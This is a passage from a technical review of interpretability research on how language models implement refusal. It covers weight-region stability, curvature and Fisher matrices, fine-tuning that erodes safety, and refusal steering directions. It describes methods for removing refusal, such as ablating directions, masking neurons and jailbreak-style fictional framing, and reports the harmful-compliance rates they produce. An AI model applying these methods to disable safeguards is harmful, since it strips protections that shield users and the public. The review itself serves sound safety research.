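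*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) applied a similar subtraction across languages, selecting attention neurons that were active on unsafe prompts but not on normal ones. Masking these neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the average harmful compliance rate over all tested languages by about 26%.

### Do other data give the same region?

A region that changes whenever the researcher changes the prompts would fail the stability test, even if removing it worked well. Li and colleagues tested the stability of four published methods, using ten data sets of harmful requests for each. For each method, they divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 when the regions are identical. They then removed from the regions every component that also ranked high for ordinary instructions and measured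 the overlap again.

The first method, from Wei and colleagues, scores individual weights with either SNIP or Wanda, which the table lists separately. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input and uses no gradients. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a matrix by how much the model's internal representations change without them. NLSR identifies important weights within a low-rank update that makes a model safer.

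| Method | IoU of ten regions | IoU after removing utility components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers. The researchers confirmed on every data set they used that middle layers begin to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but they couldn't reproduce the step that sets the block's boundaries.

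Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably identify a stable region. That is fair if the goal is to know exactly which weights to protect, but the regions overlap more than their IoU scores might suggest. An IoU over ten sets is a strict measure because a component counts as shared only if it appears in all ten. If ten regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.29, their common core makes up between 31% and 80% of each region, depending on how the remaining components are distributed. By comparison, two regions that each contained a random 1% of the weights would have an IoU of only 0.005, and ten such regions would have an IoU of practically zero. Wanda's higher scores may partly reflect weight magnitudes, which don't depend on the data.

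The drop after removing utility components matters more, because the components that remain are the ones that might serve safety alone. For example, two regions of 100 weights that share 70 have an IoU of 0.54. If 50 of those 70 also matter for ordinary replies, removing them leaves two regions of 50 that share 20, and the IoU falls to 0.25. Much of the stable part was general ability, so the subtraction that made Wei and colleagues' regions selective also makes the safety-specific part harder to identify consistently.

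Stability also depended on how much the data sets differed. Nine of the ten sets for SafeNeuron were samples from one large collection, and the tenth came from the original study. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of the nine samples to the comparison reduced the utility-free overlap by only 3.3%, but adding the original study's set last reduced it by 23.7%. When each data set covered a single category of harm, regions found with SNIP and Wanda overlapped more for categories with similar meanings (correlations between 0.51 and 0.77). So the methods come closer to passing a stability test when the new prompts resemble the old ones.

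Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, report much greater stability. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish harmful from benign prompts and selected the MLP neurons with unusually large weights in those classifiers. Averaged over ten models, the neurons selected with two different harmful data sets overlapped by 90.2%, using the same ratio of shared to total components. This is higher than Li and colleagues' figure partly because it compares two sets instead of ten. Both selections also used the same benign prompts, which were reasoning questions and so differed from the harmful requests in style and subject as well as harmfulness. Neurons that respond to style or subject would be just as stable. When only the classifier's random seed changed, the overlap was lower, at 76.8%, so some of the selection was arbitrary even with identical data.

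Regions can also contain different weights but have the same function. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a region found with one data set controls refusals on another, but Orgad and colleagues ran the equivalent test for harmful answers. They located weights using prompts from one category, such as malware, and excluded any that also belonged to the test category. Removing those weights substantially reduced harmful answers in the test category for almost every pair. The weights found for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those for a trivia task. The effect of removing the weights suggests that the categories share at least part of the mechanism.

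Gradients give some further support. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from different refusal examples lie in much the same low-dimensional subspace, so the gradient from one general example approximates that from a whole batch. We would expect this if all refusals used one mechanism, but also if they merely began with the same words. Even a subspace that all refusals share could overlap with useful learning, as Ponkshe and colleagues found for whole updates.

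Which weights are selected can depend heavily on the selection rule, as an experiment on honesty shows. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited five models to make them answer honestly when a prompt told them to lie. One rule selected weights by set difference, much as Wei and colleagues did, and the other ranked them by how much more active their inputs were under instructions to lie. The two rules chose almost entirely different weights, with an overlap of at most 0.04, yet both edits raised the average rate of honest answers on one benchmark, from 63.0% to 76.6% and 84.9%. If refusal is similar, an edit that changes it shows that the chosen weights can influence refusal, but other sets that share almost no weights with them may work as well.

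Li and colleagues tested SNIP and Wanda but not ActSVD, so their results don't show whether ActSVD's directions are stable. Those directions could be more stable than individual weights, since two data sets may give nearly the same subspace even when they rank individual weights differently. One could test this by running ActSVD on refusals from several sources and comparing the subspaces before and after subtracting the utility directions, which would need only forward passes.

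## Is refusal concentrated in sharply curved directions?

If refusal depends on a few weight directions, a small step along one of them should change refusals a lot. Curvature measures this sensitivity when computed on harmful requests rather than general text. Several groups have computed this curvature or something close to it, mostly to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal.

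### A Fisher matrix for refusals

A safety-specific Fisher matrix, F_safe, averages the same outer products of gradients as the ordinary one, but over harmful prompts and replies that are usually refusals. It therefore keeps the full curvature of directions that matter only for refusals, which averaging over general text would dilute. It also keeps the curvature of directions involved in English grammar and the meaning of the request, because refusals depend on those too.

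Researchers often compute F_safe from refusals that a person or another model wrote, which makes it an empirical Fisher matrix. Its size then depends on how well the model already predicts those refusals. In the earlier example, the reply always starts with "I" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, so the squared gradient is 0.01 and the true curvature is 0.09. If more safety training raises the probability to 0.99, the squared gradient falls to 0.0001, but the true curvature falls only to about 0.01.

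Fixed replies can also make the matrix look more concentrated. The gradients average to zero for each prompt when the replies are drawn from the model's own predictions, but if the replies are refusals the model wouldn't have written, the gradients share a component in the direction that makes such refusals more likely. If this component makes up half of each gradient's squared length, and the rest is unrelated from one example to the next, a single eigenvector accounts for about half of the total squared length.

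### Drifting into the sensitive subspace

Fine-tuning on school mathematics often weakens refusal. If only 100 of the 59 million directions in a Llama MLP matrix were sensitive for refusal, a random update would have on average about 0.0002% of its squared length in those directions, so this fine-tuning should miss them almost entirely. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes an explanation for why refusal weakens anyway.

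The paper defines a model's utility for a safety skill as the average log-probability it gives to ideal replies. If the weights change by Δθ, the loss of utility is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F_safe Δθ.

This requires the starting model's probabilities to match the ideal ones exactly for every safety skill. Otherwise the loss also has a slope, and some small changes would make the model safer. Real models fall short. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark used by *When Safety Routing Breaks*. An appendix to the first paper offers a weaker condition, but it comes close to assuming the quadratic formula. Without either condition, the formula still estimates how far the replies move from the starting model's, but that distance includes moves towards more refusal.

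The explanation needs three further conditions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the Hessian of that loss.

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few eigenvectors of F_safe hold nearly all of its curvature.
2. Initial orthogonality: g has almost no component in the subspace they span.
3. Curvature coupling: Hg, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along it, has a sizeable component in that subspace.

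If training moves the weights continuously down the gradient for a time t, then

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½ t² Hg + …

The term in t stays outside the sensitive subspace, but the term in t² enters it. The distance moved inside the subspace therefore grows as t², and the damage, which depends on the square of that distance, grows as t⁴. Suppose the only sensitive direction has curvature 100, and Hg has a component of 0.1 along it. At t = 1 the weights have moved 0.05 along this direction, and the damage is 0.125. At t = 2 they have moved 0.2, and the damage is 2, sixteen times as much. If g had pointed into the subspace from the start, doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by only four.

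The proof has a gap, however, because its approximations are only reliable for small t, where its lower bound on the damage is negative and so rules nothing out. The bound has the form γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³, where γ measures the strength of the coupling and C is a constant from the terms left out of the quadratic formula. For small t, the subtracted term is larger. For example, if γ²/8 and C are both 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0001 − 0.001 = −0.0009.

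The t⁴ rate may still be right. If the first step leaves the probabilities of all replies to harmful prompts unchanged to first order, those probabilities change in proportion to t², and the KL divergence from the starting model grows as t⁴. The coefficient would also depend on how nonlinearly the predictions change along the path, which could add to the drift or partly cancel it. If g has even a small component in the subspace, damage proportional to t² dominates while t is small.

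None of this has much empirical support yet. The researchers measured harmfulness only after training, so they didn't observe the t⁴ growth. They also didn't measure the coupling, which they say would take too much computation. Their conclusion that degradation is "structurally inevitable" holds only for models and tasks that meet the conditions. A direct test would be to plot the KL divergence on harmful prompts against training time on log-log axes and see whether the slope is closer to 4 or 2.

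### How concentrated is the spectrum?

To test for low-rank sensitivity, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe replies. They treated each weight matrix as a separate block and compressed its gradients to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every type of matrix and every layer. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero regardless of the replies' content. The decline among the first 100 is more informative, though a matrix computed from harmless text might have shown it too.

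*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares how concentrated curvature is for refusals and for science answers. It computes one empirical Fisher matrix for each block from 100 harmful prompts with refusals as targets, and another from 100 science questions with correct answers as targets. Before any extra safety training, the blocks' top eigenvectors accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science. The top five in each block accounted for 66% and 52%. In one late layer, the top eigenvector's share was 72% for refusals but only 22% for science. The difference was much smaller in estimated rank, the number of eigenvalues above a threshold, which was 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

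The curvature is more concentrated for refusals than for answers to science questions, but this may have little to do with safety. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and they presumably resemble each other far more than the science answers do. Similar replies give similar gradients, especially in a model that hasn't yet learned to produce them. Harmless prompts with equally uniform replies would be a better comparison.

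*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also tries to derive the Fisher matrix's low rank from earlier findings that safety depends on few directions in a layer's output. But if the gradients use only r of the layer's d output dimensions, the Fisher matrix can still have a rank of up to r × d, because each output direction can pair with any input direction. With r = 10 and d = 4,096, this allows 40,960 sensitive directions, which is far more than a few, though still a small fraction of the 16.8 million weights in a d × d weight matrix.

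### Does overlap predict damage?

The paper then tests whether F_safe predicts which data will weaken refusal. Its overlap score is ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in a weight matrix after fine-tuning and F is that matrix's safety Fisher block, both in the compressed space. This score is the average squared inner product between Δ and the 100 safety gradients. The researchers trained two small models on seven data sets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank change to each matrix. Gemini-2.5-Flash then rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

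| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
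| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the bad medical and financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of the explicitly harmful answers, while summaries, mathematics and random instructions scored much lower. But the score seems to separate types of data better than it predicts harm. Mathematics raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42 despite its low overlap. Instructions that an earlier study had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their overlap wasn't clearly different from that of the benign data. With LoRA, overlap and harmfulness had no clear relationship.

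The score also depends on how far the weights moved, so doubling an update without changing its direction quadruples its score. Because of the random projection, even unrelated vectors usually have a small nonzero inner product in 4,096 dimensions, so an update that has nothing to do with safety still gets a positive score. The researchers mention projection noise as one possible reason for the exception among the selected instructions. Scoring random updates of the same length would have shown how much of the pattern comes from length alone. They also had no Fisher matrix for harmless text, such as cookery questions, so we can't tell whether one would have sorted the data sets just as well.

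### Curvature after harmless fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tracks curvature during training. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, after which neither model complied with any request in the benchmark. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions then raised compliance with harmful requests to 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen.

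In Llama, the extra safety training lowered the top eigenvalue of F_safe roughly 100-fold in most layers. The harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in the final layer's MLP output matrix, while it kept falling in the middle layers. In a model trained on science questions, the corresponding eigenvalue for those questions rose 1.2-fold. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on a low-rank route through the late MLP layers, and that harmless fine-tuning makes this route sharper and so easier to disrupt.

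The fixed refusals may explain part of this. In the earlier example with the token "I", raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the squared gradient a hundredfold without changing the network's geometry. Harmless fine-tuning makes refusals less probable, which raises the gradients again. The sharpening could therefore result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger errors alone should have raised the curvature in the middle layers too.

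Sharpness also predicted fragility poorly. Before the extra safety training, the top eigenvalue of Llama's F_safe was about 100 times as large in most layers as afterwards. The same 100 instructions raised harmful compliance by 69 percentage points in this sharper model, from 6.2% to 75.4%, and by 60 points in the flatter one.

The loss of refusal was less selective than the paper suggests, at least in Llama. The flatter model's score on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about 40% of its margin over guessing. Qwen's score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%, which fits the claim better.

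Copying the residual stream after the final layer from the safe model into the damaged one, at the position where the reply starts, restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing words over complying ones. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the copied state includes the effects of every earlier layer, and only a rescaling and the conversion to token scores come after it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the damage is in the final layer. How steeply the effect rises from one late layer to the next would be better evidence.

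The study's evidence on recovery is more convincing. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. In Llama, starting the reply with a refusal phrase lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights. Most of what the model needs to refuse must therefore have survived. These results also suggest that F_safe may largely measure sensitivity in how a refusal starts, much like the weights Wei and colleagues found using only opening phrases.

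ASAM, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, acts on curvature more directly. It limited harmful compliance after the 100 instructions to 42.1% in Llama and 24.5% in Qwen, which is some evidence that curvature contributes to the damage. But ASAM flattens the fine-tuning loss, not the refusal loss, and the researchers don't report F_safe for the models trained with it.

### Pushing along single eigenvectors

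A more direct test is to move the weights along one eigenvector at a time and count refusals. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, while developing AlignGuard-LoRA, a method for protecting refusal during LoRA training. For each layer, they computed an empirical Fisher matrix of 64 or 128 dimensions and kept enough leading eigenvectors to account for 80% of the total curvature. The method penalises the part of a LoRA update that lies in the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors. Additional penalties are meant to keep that part separate from the rest of the update.

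Artificial updates along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues reduced refusals more. The paper describes this correlation as strong but doesn't give its size. However, its Fisher matrix isn't specific to safety. It was computed from the loss on the fine-tuning task, so its leading eigenvectors are the directions to which that task is most sensitive. If refusals are also sensitive to them, the natural conclusion is that the task and refusal share these directions, which counts against calling them "alignment-critical".

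The results for the whole method are hard to interpret. On a benchmark that Das and colleagues built, ordinary LoRA training on summarisation lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from 91.3% to 71.4%, while AlignGuard-LoRA kept it at 92.3%. On these figures, the method prevented the whole decline, but Das and colleagues describe the effect as a 50% reduction. Removing the Fisher penalty increased the loss of safety by about 17%, so other parts of the method may account for most of the benefit.

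### Does safety move to less influential regions?

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that refusal depends on sharply curved directions. It suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it.

Their evidence concerns the loss on harmful text. Across three models and two fine-tuning methods, the losses on individual harmful examples before and after training correlated at 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of text. They also mapped a Llama model's loss along two directions in its weights, before and after full fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature on the map changed by 1.5% for harmful text and 20.4% for general instructions.

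These measurements show that fine-tuning leaves the loss on harmful text comparatively unchanged. They don't show where refusal is located or how influential that region is, because Bach and colleagues measured neither a Fisher spectrum nor the loss on refusals. A high correlation may also reflect a wide spread in the original losses. If training adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the losses, the correlation is 0.98 when the original losses have a standard deviation of 5, but 0.71 when their standard deviation is 1.

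The result is compatible with the 11-fold sharpening in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. That study measured the loss on refusals, which can change while the loss on harmful text stays the same. Also, the maps are compared by correlation, which would show no difference even if the curvature became 11 times as large everywhere.

"Influential" can also refer to different losses. A direction may have a large effect on refusals and almost none on ordinary text, in which case it is sharp for one and flat for the other. The method that Bach and colleagues built relies on directions of this kind. It changes the weights by approximately

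Δθ = H_retain⁻¹ ∇L_harm,

where L_harm is the loss on harmful text, which the method tries to raise, and H_retain is the Hessian of the loss on the task it should preserve. Suppose two eigenvectors of H_retain have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradient of L_harm has a component of 1 along each. The update moves 0.01 along the sharp one and 1 along the flat one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful replies from 1.4% to 25.5%. The curvature-based method lowered it to 3.0%, and the score on school mathematics rose from 72.4% to 76.5%. Following ∇L_harm alone, with the same data and a similar limit on the update, left 24.5% of replies harmful and lowered a science reasoning score to 30.5%, compared with 53.3% for the curvature-based method. This is fairly good evidence that curvature on ordinary tasks helps to choose a selective update. The repair was incomplete,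 because 63.0% of replies were still harmful when the researchers supplied a compliant opening to the reply, compared with 47.4% for the original model.

### Sensitivity and specificity

High curvature in F_safe shows that refusals are sensitive to a direction. It doesn't show that anything else is insensitive to it. Take three directions with invented curvatures:

| Direction | Curvature on refusals | Curvature on ordinary text | Ratio |
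|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

A researcher who looks only at F_safe picks direction 1, and damages ordinary text almost as much as refusals by moving along it. Direction 2 is a much better candidate for a refusal mechanism, though its curvature on refusals is only a tenth as large. The relevant quantity for a direction v is the ratio

vᵀF_safe v / vᵀF_gen v,

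where F_gen comes from ordinary text. The ratio also doesn't depend on the network's arbitrary units. Its weakness is that a very small denominator makes it unreliable, so an estimate from 100 examples would be noisy.

None of the four papers reports this ratio. *When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closest, with one matrix for refusals and another for science questions in the same baseline model. It compares how concentrated the two matrices are but doesn't check whether their leading eigenvectors point the same way, and matrices can differ in concentration while sharing every eigenvector.

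The papers also differ in how they approximate curvature and in which controls they include:

| Study | Curvature estimate | Random directions | Utility control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* | Empirical Fisher by block, randomly projected | In theory only | None |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Empirical Fisher by block | None | Fisher matrix for science questions; benchmarks |
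| Das and colleagues | Empirical Fisher of the task loss, in small blocks | Compared eigenvectors with each other | Benchmarks for the finished models |
| Bach and colleagues | L-BFGS, which infers curvature from changes in gradients, for LoRA weights | Only to test robustness to weight noise | Benchmarks after the repair |

None of them used K-FAC, though Das and colleagues mention it as an option for larger models. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether K-FAC's eigenvectors would isolate refusal.

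The papers provide even less evidence about what sharp directions mean, because none of them tried to work out what such a direction responds to. An eigenvector of an unfactored Fisher block is a whole matrix of weight changes, which generally mixes many input and output directions. After a random projection, the eigenvector is no longer expressed in terms of the weights. K-FAC's rank-one components would be easier to interpret, because a researcher could check which prompts produce inputs along a component's input direction and which words its output direction makes more likely.

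## How well do steering directions isolate refusal?

Most studies of refusal in language models start from activations instead of weights. Researchers find a direction that separates the model's activations on prompts labelled harmful from those on prompts labelled harmless, then add or remove that direction as the model runs. A vector added to change a model's behaviour is called a steering vector. The labels let researchers search for refusal directly, which gives this approach a large advantage over an eigenbasis computed without them. If steering directions isolate refusal poorly, we should expect even less of an eigenbasis.

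### The difference of means

The standard method compares averages. At a given layer and token position, let μ₊ be the mean activation over harmful prompts and μ₋ the mean over harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference of means,

r = μ₊ − μ₋.

Removing the direction r from an activation h gives h − (r̂·h) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to unit length. Adding the direction gives h + r.

Arditi and colleagues tested this direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then picked the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts without changing much else. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing 100 new harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. So in 2024 a single direction seemed to pass the tests for both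 necessity and sufficiency.

It is less clear what the direction means. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The invented danger suggests that r encodes some notion of harm as well as a tendency to decline. Arditi and colleagues left the question open and accept that the direction may have no simple meaning.

The necessity result also depended on context. On another benchmark, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). With its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, it complied with only 4.4%. Qwen 72B's figures were almost equal, at 79.2% and 78.0%. Llama-2 apparently has a way of refusing that doesn't need r, at least when its instructions mention safety.

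Removing the direction had little effect on most measures of utility. Scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original scores, except in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. This test asks about misconceptions, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which Arditi and colleagues suggest are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

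They also tested Qwen 1.8B without editing its activations. A string of text that stopped the model from refusing also reduced the presence of r to about the level found in harmless prompts, while a random string of the same length left it high. This is only one model and one string, but it suggests the model uses something close to r in its ordinary operation.

The direction also corresponds to a change in the weights, because removing the rank-one component r̂(Wᵀr̂)ᵀ from a matrix W stops W from writing along r̂. This component has the same form as one of ActSVD's ranks. But r̂ comes from a contrast between two sets of prompts, whereas ActSVD's directions come from the size of a layer's outputs on one set.

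### When the direction is an eigenvector

The refusal direction can also be an eigenvector of a covariance matrix. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a forum post that previewed the paper by Arditi and colleagues, reports that the first principal component of activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts separated the two sets on its own. After a certain layer, this component was identical to the difference of means.

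This is encouraging for the activation covariance, but it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If a fraction p of the prompts is harmful, the covariance with the mean subtracted is

S + p(1 − p) r rᵀ,

where S is the average covariance within the two groups. Suppose r has length 10, the variance along r within each group is 1, and the largest variance in any other direction is 4. If half the prompts are harmful, the total variance along r is 1 + 25 = 26, so r̂ is the top eigenvector by a wide margin. If 1% are harmful, the total is about 2, and r̂ drops below the other direction. So the result in the post comes partly from the researchers' choice to supply both kinds of prompt in quantity. The covariance used in K-FAC would also keep the mean activation, which could displace r̂ from the top even with an equal mix.

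Separating two sets of prompts is also easy. Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven categories of harm at 39 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. The directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. After a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the AUC at early stages fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. A plausible explanation is that the directions had mostly been detecting vocabulary, since even a random network gives different tokens different activations. Their post is exploratory and LessWrong's automated filter rejected it, so its details deserve some caution.

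The seven directions also remained distinct to the end of training. Those for violence, drugs and financial crime were fairly similar, while the privacy direction remained different from them. A single difference of means over all harmful prompts averages these directions together, so the resulting direction depends on how many prompts from each category the researcher includes.

### Several directions that control refusal

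Gradient descent can find a more selective refusal direction than the difference of means. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used it to search for a vector that could both induce and suppress refusal, penalising changes to ordinary replies. Across seven models, removing the resulting direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less than removing the difference of means. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the new direction and to 52.8 with the difference of means. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues found must therefore have come from how they estimated the direction, not from the loss of refusal itself.

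Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such vectors. Given orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, a cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. They found cones of more than one dimension in which the directions all controlled refusal, and concluded that models have several refusal mechanisms.

A multidimensional refusal cone doesn't establish that refusal depends on more than one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation exceeds some threshold along one direction c, and let e be an unrelated direction orthogonal to c. Then (c + e)/√2 and (c − e)/√2 are orthogonal, and every vector in the cone between them has a positive component along c, so adding any of them pushes the model towards refusal. If the activation has no component along e, removing either of the two halves its component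 along c, which may be enough to bring it below the threshold. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though its refusal depends only on c.

Orthogonal directions can also depend on each other through the layers between them. For example, an early layer might write a harm signal along r₁, which a later layer reads to write a refusal signal along an orthogonal direction, r₂. Removing r₁ at the early layer would then also remove the refusal signal. Someone who tested the two directions separately would find that each is necessary, and might mistake two steps of one mechanism for two separate mechanisms.

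Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the presence of the other unchanged throughout the network. They still found more than one direction that controlled refusal under this condition, which rules out the simple chain from r₁ to r₂. But two such directions could still contribute to the same decision to refuse, because the condition concerns how strongly they appear in the activations.

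The same caution applies to curvature eigenvectors. They are orthogonal by construction, so if several of them affected refusal, we couldn't conclude that the model has several refusal mechanisms.

### Recognising harm and declining

A difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to decline, because harmful prompts usually trigger both. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied cases in which one occurs without the other. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, and compared models' activations with and without a fictional framing that often stopped the models from refusing.

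They measured how much of the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests survived the framing. At the tokens of the request itself, three models kept 75% to 80% of it in late layers, even when they went on to comply. At the tokens that introduce the reply, they kept only 9% to 14%. So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less strongly where the reply began.

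When the models refused despite the framing, the contrast at the start of the reply was still only 26% to 30% of its usual strength. Either a much weaker signal than usual can be enough for a refusal, or something besides this direction contributes to it.

Son and colleagues found that safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge also shift activations in similar ways. Where the two shifts were most alike, about 85% to 90% of the squared length of each lay along a common direction. In the final layer of a Llama model, this direction raised the scores of words like "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two shifts involved words such as "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

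A classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their harmless counterparts also classified 80% to 86% of knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals got only 58% to 63% of safety cases right. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared part of the mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge classifier, which was about 95% accurate on knowledge prompts, relied on an easy cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that was missing from the safety prompts.

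If the common direction controls declining in general, removing it should make a model more willing to answer questions about things that don't exist. The lower TruthfulQA scores after removal would fit that prediction. But the prediction is still untested, because Son and colleagues only added directions in their steering experiments. This increased refusals strongly in Llama and less in Gemma.

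### Repeated opening words

Refusal may look one-dimensional partly because the refusals in the training data begin alike. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the loss on the first token of the reply. Let w_y be the vector that the network's output layer uses to score token y, and let p(y) be the probability the model gives that token. If the training reply starts with token t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is

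g = Σ_y p(y) w_y − w_t.

Training moves the activation against this gradient and so towards w_t. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts towards the same vector, regardless of topic. If refusals start with many different words, it pushes them in many directions.

Labunets measures the spread of a set of vectors by its stable rank, which is their total squared length divided by the largest amount of it that lies along any one direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors are parallel, and k if they are split equally among k orthogonal directions. For the targets themselves, it is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if refusals are split equally among 16 first tokens.

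The experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Across 60 harmful prompts, the activations, measured from the mean activation of harmless prompts, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Small training steps towards refusals moved the activations along roughly the same axis as the refusal direction, and steps towards other replies moved them the opposite way. The match was partial, with an average cosine of 0.56 between the main axis of these changes and the refusal direction in one middle layer.

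Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words, and compared versions that had reached a similar refusal rate. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing the difference of means prevented fewer refusals. This is the most useful of the experiments because it changed the openings while keeping the questions fixed. However, it was small and tested removing only one direction. Removing several directions might prevent the more varied refusals just as easily.

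Comparing OLMo-2's released training stages weakens the explanation somewhat. After supervised fine-tuning, the model already refused nearly all of the harmful prompts, but removing the refusal direction had much less effect than it did after later training. The directions and their stable ranks were very similar across these stages, so stable rank doesn't explain the difference. Some other change in later training must have made the model more dependent on the direction.

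If the refusals used to compute the gradient covariance G all start with the same words, its leading eigenvectors might mainly reflect that opening too. Varying the first words of the refusals while keeping the requests the same would show how much of G's concentration in those eigenvectors comes from wording.

### Eigenvectors from a harmfulness predictor

An eigenbasis can also use labels directly. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trained a nonlinear predictor f to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is then

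M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where each xᵢ is the activation for one of n prompts. A recursive feature machine (RFM) alternates between fitting f and recomputing M, which tells the predictor which directions to pay attention to.

M has the same form as a Fisher matrix, but its gradients come from the predictor, not from the language model's loss. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions in which predicted harmfulness changes fastest. The language model may not use these directions in the same way, or at all.

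Winninger used 720 pairs of prompts with similar topics and structure, such as breaking into a database and securing one, which should reduce the influence of vocabulary. The table gives the harmful compliance rate after removing the difference of means or the leading eigenvectors of M.

| Model | Unedited | Difference of means | 1 eigenvector | 3 eigenvectors | 5 eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
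| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

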